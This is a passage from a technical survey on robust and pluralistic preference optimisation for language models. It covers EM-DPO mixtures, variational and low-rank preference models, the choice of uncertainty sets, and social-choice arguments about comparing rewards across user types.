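With 30% of preferences flipped, Dr. DPO did best and both versions of DPO-PRO did worse than ordinary DPO. DPO-PRO did best when 60% were flipped. But when more than half are flipped, the data favour the worse response on average, so a method can do well by learning less from them.

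In a second experiment, a language model wrote rules for allocating phone calls in a maternal health programme. DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% with clean data to 63.9% with 30% of the preferences flipped, while DPO's fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. Noise shouldn't improve training that much, so the measurements may be unreliable.

Defenders of divergence balls can reply that if the ball contains a hidden group's distribution, that group's loss can't exceed the worst-case loss, even if the worst-case distribution consists mostly of mistakes. Noise weakens this guarantee but doesn't make it false. How useful the guarantee is depends on how low the bound is. In the example, a ball that includes the brevity users guarantees them a loss of at most 0.69, which an untrained reference policy already achieves.

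A more practical reply is to let the adversary reweight annotators. If comparisons are linked to the people who made them, a developer can average each person's losses and put the KL ball around the distribution of people. One mistaken choice then has little effect on a person's weight, while someone who regularly disagrees with the policy still has a high average loss. With enough comparisons per person, a KL radius of 0.13 would raise the brevity users' share to 42%, compared with only 35% when the same radius is applied to single comparisons. The difference matters because medium becomes the better response at 40%.

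Neither reply helps when an opinion is missing from the data. The KL divergence from a dataset is infinite for any distribution that includes a comparison the dataset lacks, so KLDPO can only reweight comparisons that someone made. If no one who prefers brief answers took part, the adversary can only give more weight to the times when users who prefer detail chose a brief answer. If a prompt has only one vote, and it is for the detailed response, there is no opposite vote to reweight.

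Other balls can include preferences that are not in the sample. A total variation ball in principle contains distributions with new comparisons, although Mandal and colleagues' algorithm only reweights the ones in each batch. TPO can flip any label, and DPO-PRO can do the same if the developer treats single votes as uncertain. In each case the adversary can add opposing opinions that are not in the data, on questions of fact as easily as on matters of taste. A developer who flips 5% of all labels therefore also allows for users who prefer wrong answers, and so gives up some confidence in correct ones.

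## Mixtures of user types learned from the data

If comparisons are linked to the people who made them, mixture methods can use recurring preferences to estimate which user types exist and what share of the population each one has. Training then produces the uncertainty set, although the developer still has to choose what kind of mixture to fit and which of its users to protect.

### Assigning annotators to types by degree

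Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, fit the mixture with expectation-maximization (EM), a standard algorithm that alternates between guessing hidden labels and refitting the model to those guesses. Their version, EM-DPO, assumes $K$ user types. Each type $k$ has its own policy $\pi_k$ and a share $\eta_k$ of the annotators. The policy's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, gives a Bradley–Terry probability $P_k$ for every recorded choice, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

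1. For each annotator $i$, use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability $\gamma_{ik}$ that the annotator belongs to type $k$.
2. Set each share $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over all annotators.
3. Update each policy $\pi_k$ by DPO, multiplying the loss on annotator $i$'s comparisons by $\gamma_{ik}$.

If annotator $i$ made choices $j=1,\dots,m_i$, the probability in the first step is

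$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_{j=1}^{m_i}P_k(y_w^{ij}\succ y_l^{ij}\mid x^{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\eta_l\prod_{j=1}^{m_i}P_l(y_w^{ij}\succ y_l^{ij}\mid x^{ij})}.$$

In the running example, suppose the algorithm already has the correct rewards and shares, and each annotator makes one choice between the detailed and brief responses. About 27% choose brief. Hard clustering, as in MaxMin-RLHF, would count all of them as brevity users. EM-DPO assigns a 65% probability of being a brevity user to each annotator who chose brief, and a 3% probability to each who chose detailed. The average over all annotators is 20%, which is the true share. If an annotator instead made three choices and chose brief every time, the probability would be 99%.

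If all $K$ policies started out identical, every annotator would belong equally to every type and nothing would make the policies diverge. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start from clusters found by K-means, a simple algorithm that groups nearby points. They warn that EM can still converge to a poor solution.

### From several policies to one

A system that knows a user's type can use the policy for that type. For users of unknown type, Chidambaram and colleagues train a single policy to minimise the largest regret. They use regret because it cancels any constant added to one type's rewards. The regret of type $k$ needs no separate reward model:

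$$R_k(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The single policy then solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{w\in\Delta_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\big[R_k(\pi)\big]_+\;+\;\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Regret can be negative here because $\pi_k$ maximises reward minus a KL penalty, so another policy may earn more reward by moving further from the reference policy. The maximum runs over the whole simplex, so the fitted shares $\eta_k$ don't appear.

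Solving this problem directly requires generating new responses throughout training and scoring them under all $K$ policies. One variant that needs less computation only mixes the policies that EM-DPO has already trained. In the running example without a KL penalty, one of those policies gives the detailed response and the other gives the brief one. The best mixture chooses each with equal probability, which gives each type a regret of 1. The medium response would give each type a regret of 0.8, but no mixture of the two policies produces it.

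The variant that Chidambaram and colleagues tested reweights annotators instead. It gives annotator $i$ a weight of $\sum_k w_k\gamma_{ik}$, runs DPO for a few batches, raises $w_k$ for the types with the most regret, and repeats. This makes a type's influence depend on its share of the annotators again. When all the $w_k$ are equal, every annotator has the same weight, and the update is ordinary DPO on the pooled data. In the example, the brevity users would need a $w_k$ four times as large as the detail users' to have equal influence. The test ran for 20 rounds with a step size of 0.01. Even if the updates accumulate, a type whose regret stayed 3 points above another's would end with only about 1.8 times its weight. The tested procedure may therefore end far from the min-max policy.

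### Tests on surveys and personalities

The first test simulated annotators from survey results for Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each of 1,500 training users answered 32 questions, drawing answers from the national percentages, and a random other answer served as the rejected one. The base model was Mistral 7B, and the algorithm had no country labels. For each country, Chidambaram and colleagues scored the fitted policy that suited it best. The accuracies on held-out comparisons, in per cent, were:

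| Training | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One policy, ordinary DPO | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| One policy per K-means cluster | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| One policy per true country | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |

EM-DPO is more accurate than ordinary DPO in two countries and less accurate in the other two. Even training on the true labels improves accuracy little, so these countries may not disagree enough for a mixture to matter. In all four countries, EM-DPO had the largest reward gaps between chosen and rejected answers, larger even than those from training on the true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it found structure within countries, but larger gaps without higher accuracy could equally mean that the policies had become more confident.

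The second test used phrases scored on five personality traits. Two of the three simulated personalities had exactly opposite rewards and each made up 30% of users, while the third made up 40%. Each user made only one choice. This is the hardest case for a mixture, because one choice between two phrases per user can't in general determine the types. When users chose among three phrases, EM-DPO predicted the choices of each opposite personality with 58% accuracy. With two phrases, its accuracy was 52% and 55%, compared with 53% and 51% for ordinary DPO. Training on the true labels reached 76% and 77%, so EM-DPO failed to recover most of the structure. For the third personality, EM-DPO reached 63% with three phrases and 65% with two, below the 67% of ordinary DPO and the 71% of training on the true labels.

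The combined policies did better on the criterion they were trained for, the largest regret among the fitted types. On the survey data, this was 1.73 after min-max training, 3.18 after ordinary DPO and 3.54 for a policy that picked one of the fitted policies at random. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. Both the types and the rewards used to measure regret came from EM-DPO, so if the fitted types are wrong, a low figure is little evidence of low regret among actual users.

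### Populations without separate types

Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably vary continuously. Several methods replace the assumption of separate types, each with a different assumption about the shape of the population.

An influential early version is variational preference learning. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, gave each user an unseen list of numbers $z$ and trained a reward model $r(x,y,z)$ that takes it as an input. A second network, the encoder, reads a user's comparisons $\mathcal{D}_i$ and returns a Gaussian distribution $q(z\mid\mathcal{D}_i)$ over the possible values of $z$. Training maximises

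$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\mathcal{D}_i)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\mathcal{D}_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where the prior $p(z)$ is usually a standard Gaussian. The first term rewards accurate predictions of the user's choices, and the second keeps users near a common centre.

This assumes that the population forms a single smooth cluster in the space of $z$. The assumption is weak because the reward network can map that cluster to almost any collection of rewards, including separate clusters. But the Gaussian gives some probability to every $z$, including values between clusters and far from any annotator, and the reward network produces a reward function for each of them. Optimizing for the worst case over all $z$ would therefore protect hypothetical users whose reward functions are only the network's extrapolations.

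Poddar and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users who judged answers by either helpfulness or honesty. They kept only the comparisons on which the two criteria disagreed. A GPT-2 version of their model predicted 75% of choices, while a single reward model did no better than chance. With four kinds of user, their model predicted 61% and the single reward model 53%. They noted that realistic preference data from diverse users did not yet exist at scale.

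*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the encoder can place users with different preferences in the same region, which makes their types indistinguishable. A robust method that relied on this output could not identify a minority to protect. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) proposes a different prior, based on a differentiable approximation to picking one of several categories. This prior moves the model back towards separate types.

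*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) gives each user an ideal point in a learned space, and the user prefers responses closer to it. Each ideal point is a weighted average of a small number $K$ of shared prototype points, with weights that sum to one, so all users lie inside a shape with the prototypes at its corners. In a second version, the prototypes depend on the prompt and the reward is linear in the user's weights, so the worst case over all weights is at a prototype, as it was for fixed lists of rewards.

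PAL worked well when Chen and colleagues added disagreement to the data. They tinted images to appeal to two groups with different colour preferences, and accuracy rose from 75.4% with one shared preference to 95.2%. But the number of prototypes made almost no difference on real judgements of summaries. Accuracy for annotators in the training data was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data collection, in which strict instructions make annotators judge alike. In a public set of image comparisons, annotators agreed on 94% of the pairs that more than one of them had labelled. When data contain so little disagreement, extra prototypes can fit little except noise.

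Low-rank methods apply the same idea directly to rewards. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn $d$ basis rewards $R_1,\dots,R_d$ together with a weight vector $w_i$ for each user:

$$\min_{R,\ \{w_i\in\Delta_d\}}\ \sum_i\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_i|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}_i}-\log\sigma\big(w_i\cdot(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l))\big).$$

Dividing by $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ gives every person equal influence, however many comparisons each supplied. For a new user, the method keeps the basis fixed and fits only the $d$ weights, so a few comparisons can be enough. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) instead puts the shared part in the reward model's parameters. For each user, it adds the product of a common matrix and an individual matrix to those parameters.

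The population in LoRe is a region of the simplex over learned rewards, but comparisons don't determine how far that simplex extends. Basis rewards of (2, 1.2, 0) and (0, 1.2, 2) for the detailed, medium and brief responses fit the running example exactly. So do (3, 1.2, −1) and (−1, 1.2, 3), if detail users put 75% of their weight on the first reward and brevity users put 25% on it. With this wider basis, the worst case for the detailed response over the whole simplex is −1 instead of 0, because the simplex includes a user who puts all their weight on the second reward, and no one has observed such a user. It would be safer to take the worst case over the weights that actual annotators received.

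*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) assumes that each user's reward is a linear function $\theta_i\cdot\phi(x,y)$ of known features $\phi$, but makes no assumption about how $\theta_i$ is distributed across users. A transformer takes some of a user's comparisons as input and predicts the next one without changing its parameters.

Sun and colleagues prove that their simplified transformer mispredicts some users even with unlimited comparisons. It summarises a person's choices by an average that is a nonlinear function of $\theta_i$, then applies one linear map to the average, and no linear map can invert that function for every user. They conclude that adapting to unseen users from binary comparisons is impossible in general, but their proof covers only a single layer of linear attention. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons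 from one person determine a linear reward, so the failure comes from the network rather than the data.

The remedy is to record how long people take to decide, since close decisions take longer. Let $v$ be the difference in reward, $z=\pm1$ the choice and $t$ the response time. Under a standard model of decision-making, in which evidence drifts at random until it reaches a threshold, $v=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[z]/\mathbb{E}[t]$, and this ratio is linear in $\theta_i$. On simulated users unlike those in training, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69% to 88%. When 42 people chose between food gambles, accuracy for held-out participants rose from 63% to 71% with 16 example choices. Few preference datasets for language models include response times, and the time people need to read long answers would complicate the measurement.

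All these continuous methods adapt to users who have already supplied some comparisons, but the robust problem remains for users who have supplied none. PAL assigns these users the average of its learned ideal points, which repeats the averaging that mixture models were designed to avoid.

### Turning a fitted mixture into an uncertainty set

A fitted mixture describes the population but doesn't determine what the policy should guard against. Suppose training returns types with values $V_1(\pi),\dots,V_K(\pi)$ and estimated shares $\hat\eta_1,\dots,\hat\eta_K$. The developer could build at least four different uncertainty sets from these types and shares.

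**The support.** Every type with a positive share gets full protection:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{k:\,\hat\eta_k>0}V_k(\pi).$$

Chidambaram and colleagues make this choice but use regret instead of value. The choice suits a developer who trusts the learned user types but has no confidence in their estimated shares of the population.

**The worst-off fraction.** The policy maximises the average value among the worst-served fraction $\alpha$ of users:

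$$\max_\pi\ \min_{w\in\mathcal{W}_\alpha}\sum_k w_kV_k(\pi),\qquad \mathcal{W}_\alpha=\{w\in\Delta_K: w_k\le\hat\eta_k/\alpha\}.$$

If $\alpha=1$, this is the population average. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest share, it is the same as protecting the support. For a continuous population, the inner minimum equals

$$\max_t\Big\{t-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[t-V_z(\pi)\big]_+\Big\},$$

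which a developer can estimate by sampling users from the fitted model. The Gaussian's endless support then causes no difficulty, because distant values of $z$ are rare.

**A ball around the shares.** The population may drift after data collection while the types stay the same:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{w\in\Delta_K:\,D(w,\hat\eta)\le\rho}\ \sum_k w_kV_k(\pi).$$

This is a divergence ball over people rather than comparisons. Jian and Yang's outer ball in TPO has the same form but uses given groups instead of fitted types.

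**A confidence region.** The shares and rewards are estimates, so the set can include every mixture that explains the data nearly as well as the best one. If $L$ is the likelihood of the recorded choices and $c$ a cut-off, the set and objective are

$$\mathcal{C}=\{(\eta,r):\log L(\hat\eta,\hat r)-\log L(\eta,r)\le c\},\qquad \max_\pi\ \min_{(\eta,r)\in\mathcal{C}}\sum_k\eta_kV_k(\pi;r_k).$$

With more annotators and comparisons, this region shrinks around the mixtures that fit the data equally well. If only one remains, the objective becomes its population average, which in the running example means giving everyone the detailed response. A confidence region by itself guards against estimation error but doesn't protect a well-measured minority. A developer who wants both protections would have to apply one of the other three rules to the mixtures in the region.

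### A spurious type

The choice of set matters most when the mixture contains a type that corresponds to no real group, which can easily happen. Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of types, $K$, by checking when the reward gaps on validation data stopped growing. They used four types for both datasets, although the personality data contained only three. The extra type may be a harmless copy of a real one, or it may consist of annotators who fit no other type.

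Suppose EM-DPO finds a third type in the running example, making up 2% of annotators, with rewards of 0 for the detailed and medium responses and 0.5 for the brief one. Someone of this type would choose brief over detailed 62% of the time and detailed over medium half the time. Careless annotators who lean slightly towards the shorter answer would make similar choices.

The medium response is now worth 0 to the worst-off type, so it is no longer the max-min policy. Only the brief response helps the third type, and the detailed response helps detail users the most. If $b$ is the probability of the brief response, the two types get equal value when $0.5b=2(1-b)$, which gives $b=0.8$. The new policy is 80% brief and 20% detailed. The third type rises from 0 to 0.4, but detail users, who are most of the population, fall from 1.2 to 0.4, and the average over everyone falls from 1.18 to 0.64. The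 policy would be the same if the third type had only 0.01% of annotators.

Rules that use the shares avoid this shift towards brief, but some still change the policy. In the table, the original types keep their relative proportions, at 78.4% and 19.6%. The fraction and the two radii are chosen so that, with only the original types, each set is just large enough to include a population split evenly between them.

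| Rule | Policy with two types | Policy with three types | Worst-case value with three types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population average | Detailed | Detailed | 1.57 |
| Support | Medium | 80% brief, 20% detailed | 0.40 |
| Worst-off 40% | Medium | Medium | 1.14 |
| KL ball, radius 0.223 | Medium | 68% medium, 32% detailed | 1.05 |
| Total variation ball, radius 0.3 | Medium | Detailed | 0.97 |

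The worst-off fraction is the most stable of the robust rules because it limits the third type's weight to $0.02/0.4$, or 5%. The third type changes the policy only when $\alpha$ is below about 4.5%. A total variation ball, by contrast, lets the adversary add 30 percentage points to any type, however small. Against the medium response, the adversary gives all 30 to the third type, and the average falls to 0.82. Against the detailed response, the average falls only to 0.97, so the robust policy becomes the detailed response. The brevity users, a real minority, then get nothing, because a few careless annotators have in effect removed their protection. The KL ball makes it harder for the adversary to inflate a tiny share, and the policy moves only part of the way toward the detailed response.

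Min-max regret keeps the medium response here only because the third type can never lose more than 0.5. If the third type's rewards were 0, 0 and 2, the min-max regret policy would be an even mix of detailed and brief responses, again regardless of that type's share.

A developer could protect every type in the support except those below a minimum share, say 5%. But EM can split one real group into several similar types. If it divided the brevity users into five types with 4% each, this rule would discard them all. The worst-off fraction and the share balls avoid this problem because they give the same answer whether identical types are separate or merged.

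None of these rules distinguishes careless annotators from people with an unusual need. The worst-off 40% rule gives the 2% nothing, whichever they are.

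## Comparing one user's reward with another's

The max-min policies in the running example all rely on a table in which a reward of 1.2 means the same for a detail user as for a brevity user. Real comparisons don't supply such a table, because they show only how much better one response is than another for the same person. Applying a max-min objective requires knowing which of two people is worse off.

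### The missing constant

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards. A developer must therefore set the level of a reward by convention or, as Liu and colleagues suggest, use the reward only to compare and rank responses. The convention is harmless when there is a single reward, because adding the same constant to every response's reward never changes which policy is best. But when there are two user types, each type's reward has its own constant.

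Suppose we add 1 to all the brevity users' rewards, so that the detailed, medium and brief responses are worth 1, 2.2 and 3 to them. Every choice probability stays the same, so we couldn't tell the new table from the old one with any number of comparisons. But the medium response is now worth 2.2 to brevity users and only 1.2 to detail users. The max-min policy gives the detailed response half the time and the medium one half the time, which is worth an average of 1.6 to each type. If we add 2 instead of 1, the detailed response is worth 2 to both types, and the max-min policy always gives it. Adding these constants to the detail users' rewards instead likewise moves the policy towards the brief response.

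The problem extends beyond this example. If no other policy beats policy A for every type at once, we can make A optimal under a max-min objective by subtracting from each type's rewards the value that type gets from A. This makes A's worst-case value 0, and no other policy has a higher one. So if the constants can be chosen freely, the objective rules out only the policies that a developer could improve for every type at once.

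In MaxMin-RLHF, the training loss doesn't depend on a reward model's constant, so the constant's value depends on the model's starting parameters and the path training took. Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm then picks the group with the lowest average learned reward, without first putting the groups' rewards on a common level. In their main tests, the two groups' win rates against the original model differed by at most 2.5 percentage points, so a large offset between the reward models seems unlikely there, although the tests used too few prompts (50) to rule out a moderate one.

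Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) state their convention explicitly in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. Each group of annotators, or party, has a reward that is linear in known features of the prompt and response, plus a constant $C_0$ that is the same for every party. They note that changing $C_0$ can change the best policy, and that their guarantees hold only for the chosen value. This matters for one of their objectives, which multiplies the parties' values together. Under a max-min objective, the value of $C_0$ doesn't affect the best policy, but the assumption that the parties share it is important. Whether they share it depends on how the developer defines the features. Adding a fixed vector $v$ to every feature vector leaves every comparison unchanged but adds $\theta_m\cdot v$ to party $m$'s reward, where $\theta_m$ is that party's list of coefficients.

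### Why only weighted sums survive

Shirali and colleagues turn the free constants into a general argument against max-min. They consider a rule $f$ that takes the rewards of one response for each of $K$ user types and returns a single score. They require $f$ to order the responses in the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. Their Proposition 3.1 concludes that $f$ must be affine:

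$$f(r_1,\dots,r_K)=a_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k r_k.$$

The proof has four steps:

1. Adding a constant $c_k$ to each type's rewards changes no choice probability, so $f(r+c)$ must order the responses as $f(r)$ does, for every list of constants $c$.
2. If the responses are varied enough for each type's reward to take any value in some interval, then $f(r'+c)-f(r+c)$ must equal some function $\psi(r'-r)$.
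3. Setting $c=-r$ gives $f(r'-r)=f(0)+\psi(r'-r)$, and substituting this back gives $\psi(s+t)=\psi(s)+\psi(t)$.
4. If $f$ is continuous or monotone, the only functions $\psi$ with this property are linear, so $f$ is affine.

The second step claims slightly too much. The exponential of the average reward isn't affine, but it orders responses as the average does, whatever the constants. A requirement about orderings therefore implies only that $f$ ranks responses as some weighted sum would. The full conclusion follows if $f$ is the reward in KL-penalised training and the resulting policy must stay the same, which is how Shirali and colleagues introduce the proposition. The minimum of the rewards fails both requirements.

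The proposition doesn't specify the weights. If the developer gives detail users and brevity users equal weight, medium has the highest score. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards raises all three scores equally, so medium stays ahead. A developer can therefore protect a minority by fixing a higher weight for it in advance, but can't let the weights depend on who currently has the lowest reward. Shirali and colleagues prefer to weight types by their share of the population for an ethical reason separate from the proof, which is that any other choice counts people unequally.

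The proposition's objection to max-min holds even though $f$ scores single responses and max-min compares the expected values of whole policies, because adding a constant to a user's reward for every response adds the same constant to the value of every policy. One of the paper's footnotes gives an exception, Borda count, which produces the same ordering for every choice of constants. The proposition doesn't apply to it because it scores a response using the rewards of other responses as well. Rules that measure each user's reward against a benchmark are exempt for the same reason, so the proposition excludes taking the minimum of raw rewards but not every worst-case objective.

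### Levels and gains in social choice theory

Economists studied this problem long before language models existed, and *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) summarises their results. Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a social ranking, without comparing welfare between people. He proved that no such rule can respect unanimous preferences, rank two alternatives without regard to a third, and avoid making one person a dictator. Amartya Sen showed that allowing some comparisons between people makes more rules possible. Later work by Kevin Roberts, and by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, established which rules each kind of comparison permits.

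A max-min rule requires comparing users' reward levels to tell who is worse off, while an average requires comparing how much one person gains from a change with how much another loses. Bradley–Terry data can support comparisons of gains and losses if everyone's choices are equally noisy, but it can never support comparisons of levels. This is why the argument by Shirali and colleagues favours an average.

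Another argument for averaging doesn't depend on what data can reveal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies summing utilities with a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that each user ranks lotteries by expected utility, that society does too, that society treats users alike, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every user is. Under these assumptions, society must rank lotteries by the sum of the users' utilities. Max-min violates the assumption that society ranks lotteries by expected utility. In the example, it scores the detailed and brief responses both at 0 but a coin toss between them at 1, whereas a society that maximised expected utility would be indifferent between all three. A defender of max-min can answer that the coin toss is better because it gives both types a chance. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't provide a way to find a common unit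 for adding up different people's utilities.

### Measuring users against a benchmark

The simplest repair is to replace value with regret, as the mixture method of Chidambaram and colleagues does. A constant raises a type's best achievable value and its actual value by the same amount, so it cancels from the difference. In the example, the medium response gives each type a regret of 0.8, whatever constants we add. Any move towards the detailed or brief response would increase the regret of one type, so minimising the largest regret selects medium again. If both values include the KL penalty, regret has a compact form:

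$$R_k(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_k$ is the best policy for type $k$ alone. The robust policy is then the one whose largest divergence from these specialist policies is smallest.

Minimising the largest regret protects the people who give up the most, who may not be the worst off. Someone who reads English poorly might find all three responses nearly useless. They would have almost no regret, although an objective based on true levels of welfare would put them first. Regret also depends on responses that the policy never gives. Suppose a new one-word answer is worth 3 to brevity users and −10 to detail users. Brevity users' best possible reward rises from 2 to 3, which adds 1 to their regret under every policy. The policy that minimises the largest regret changes from medium to an even mix of medium and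 brief, even though it still never gives the one-word answer.

Another benchmark is the reference policy, with each type judged by its improvement, $V_k(\pi)-V_k(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The constant cancels here too. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) subtracts the reference value even when it trains a separate policy for each user. Its method takes the worst case over all the rewards that nearly fit a user's comparisons. Those comparisons limit only differences between rewards, so without the subtraction, the worst case could reflect an arbitrary constant. When the paper trains one policy for everyone, however, it subtracts the reference value only after combining the users' rewards. A constant shared by all users still cancels, but a constant belonging to one user generally doesn't, unless the rule for combining rewards is a plain average.

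Judging types by improvement assumes that the reference policy is a fair starting point. If it gives the three responses equal probability, the robust policy always gives the medium response, and each type gains 0.13. If the reference policy gives the detailed response 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, the robust policy gives the detailed response 70% of the time and the medium one 30%. Both types gain only 0.04, and brevity users end up with a reward of 0.36 while detail users get 1.76. If the reference policy always gives the detailed response, any change that helps brevity users hurts detail users, so the robust policy is the same as the reference policy.

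A win rate is the probability that a user prefers the policy's response to one from a baseline. It depends only on differences in reward, and a developer can measure it by asking people, without a reward model. If the baseline chooses each response with equal probability and ties count as half a win, the medium response wins 53% of the time for each type of user and is again the max-min choice. However, win rates barely distinguish a bad response from a much worse one. Shirali and colleagues describe a minority for whom one response has a reward of 0.5 and an offensive one has −10. Against the first response, the offensive one would win about 0.003% of the time, and a less offensive response with a reward of −4 would win 1.1%. Replacing the offensive response with the less offensive one raises the minority's reward by 6 but its win rate by only about one percentage point, so an objective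 based on win rates gives little weight to the improvement.

Finally, the developer can normalise the rewards. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) both assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Both apply distortion, the ratio that Brodkey and colleagues use for groups, to the average over all users, and this ratio has no meaning without a zero point. In the running example, the brief response has a distortion of 4, but adding 10 to everyone's rewards lowers it to 1.1.

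Limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 is enough for the results that Gölz and colleagues prove about averages, but it may not settle a max-min problem. They multiply utility differences by a number $\beta$, unrelated to the KL penalty, to get the differences in the Bradley–Terry formula. If $\beta$ is 2, the rewards in the example correspond to utilities that span the whole range from 0 to 1, so the constants are fixed. If $\beta$ is 4, the utilities span only half that range. The brevity users' utilities might then run from 0 to 0.5 or from 0.5 to 1, and this difference is enough to change the max-min policy from medium to detailed. A stricter rule, known as unit range, gives every user's worst response a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. This fixes the constant, but it assumes that everyone's worst response is equally bad and everyone's best equally good.

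### Different scales

Subtracting a benchmark doesn't put different types' rewards on a common scale. Suppose the brevity users' rewards are half as large, at 0, 0.6 and 1. The medium response now gives them less reward than it gives detail users, so the max-min policy chooses the brief response 37.5% of the time and the medium response 62.5% of the time. Each type's expected reward is then 0.75. For detail users, this is a drop from 1.2, caused by brevity users caring less about which response they get.

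Unlike a constant, this change does affect comparisons. Brevity users with the smaller rewards choose brief over detailed 73% of the time instead of 88%. But the flatter pattern has two explanations. Let $\lambda_k$ measure how consistently type $k$ chooses the response it values more:

$$P_k(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(\lambda_k\,[r_k(y_1)-r_k(y_2)]\big).$$

From comparisons, a developer can estimate only the product of $\lambda_k$ and the reward differences. Brevity users may therefore have half as much at stake, or they may have as much at stake as before but judge half as consistently, perhaps because they read the responses quickly. The max-min policy is the 37.5% mix in the first case and medium in the second. Disagreement within a group also brings its pooled choices closer to an even split, so a developer could mistake a divided group for one that hardly cares.

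The usual assumption is that $\lambda_k$ is the same for everyone. Gölz and colleagues use one value of $\beta$ for all users, and Shirali and colleagues use one choice function for all types. The method depends on some randomness in the choices. Gölz and colleagues observe that if people always chose the response they valued more, a strong preference would look the same as a weak one.

The average has the same problem. If each type's rewards can be multiplied by any positive number, a sum with fixed positive weights can favour either type. With equal weights in the example, multiplying the brevity users' rewards by 10 makes the brief response best, and dividing them by 10 makes the detailed response best. A weighted sum keeps the same ordering under every rescaling only if it puts all the weight on one type, which is the dictatorship that Arrow's conditions forbid. The argument against max-min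 would therefore also count against the average if Shirali and colleagues didn't assume a common scale.

An error in the scale of a user's reward can shift the policy in either direction, depending on the benchmark. The table gives the max-min policy for each measure of a user's welfare. The reference policy and the baseline for win rates both use equal probabilities. For regret, the table gives the policy that minimizes the largest regret of any user.

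| Measure | Original rewards | Brevity users' rewards plus 1 | Brevity users' rewards halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw value | Medium | 50% detailed, 50% medium | 37.5% brief, 62.5% medium |
| Regret | Medium | Medium | 29% detailed, 71% medium |
| Improvement over the reference policy | Medium | Medium | 4% brief, 96% medium |
| Win rate against the baseline | Medium | Medium | 3% brief, 97% medium |
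| Unit range | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Under raw value, the type with weaker stated preferences gains, because the policy must change more to bring that type up to the other's level. Regret has the opposite effect, because halving the brevity users' rewards also halves what they can lose, so the policy moves towards the detail users. The other two measures change little here. Medium is only slightly better than the benchmark for either type, so halving one type's rewards opens only a small gap between them.

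Unit range rescales every type's rewards to run from 0 to 1, so everyone has equal stakes. This can help when a fitted mixture contains a spurious type. In the previous section, the type with rewards of 0, 0 and 0.5 moved the max-min policy to 80% brief. Under unit range, the policy becomes an even mix of detailed and brief. A few careless annotators still have a great deal of influence, and the rule would also shrink the rewards of someone with an unusually serious need.

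A rule that multiplies users' gains does not require choosing a unit. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* mentions Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the users' rewards after subtracting each user's minimum. The subtraction removes the constants, and rescaling one type's rewards multiplies the product by the same factor for every policy, so neither changes which policy is best. In the example, this rule gives medium in all three columns. But it is not a worst-case objective, because it allows a loss to the worst-off type whenever another type's gain is proportionally larger.

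Measuring everyone's welfare in money may not provide a common unit. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) calls utilities comparable when they can be interpreted as amounts of a common unit, and shows that money measures can fail this test even when they use the same reference prices for everybody. In its example, adding up the money measures reverses the choice of policy that comparable utilities would support. What people would pay for a better answer is therefore not necessarily a fair measure of how much it matters to them.

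### Which methods depend on the comparison

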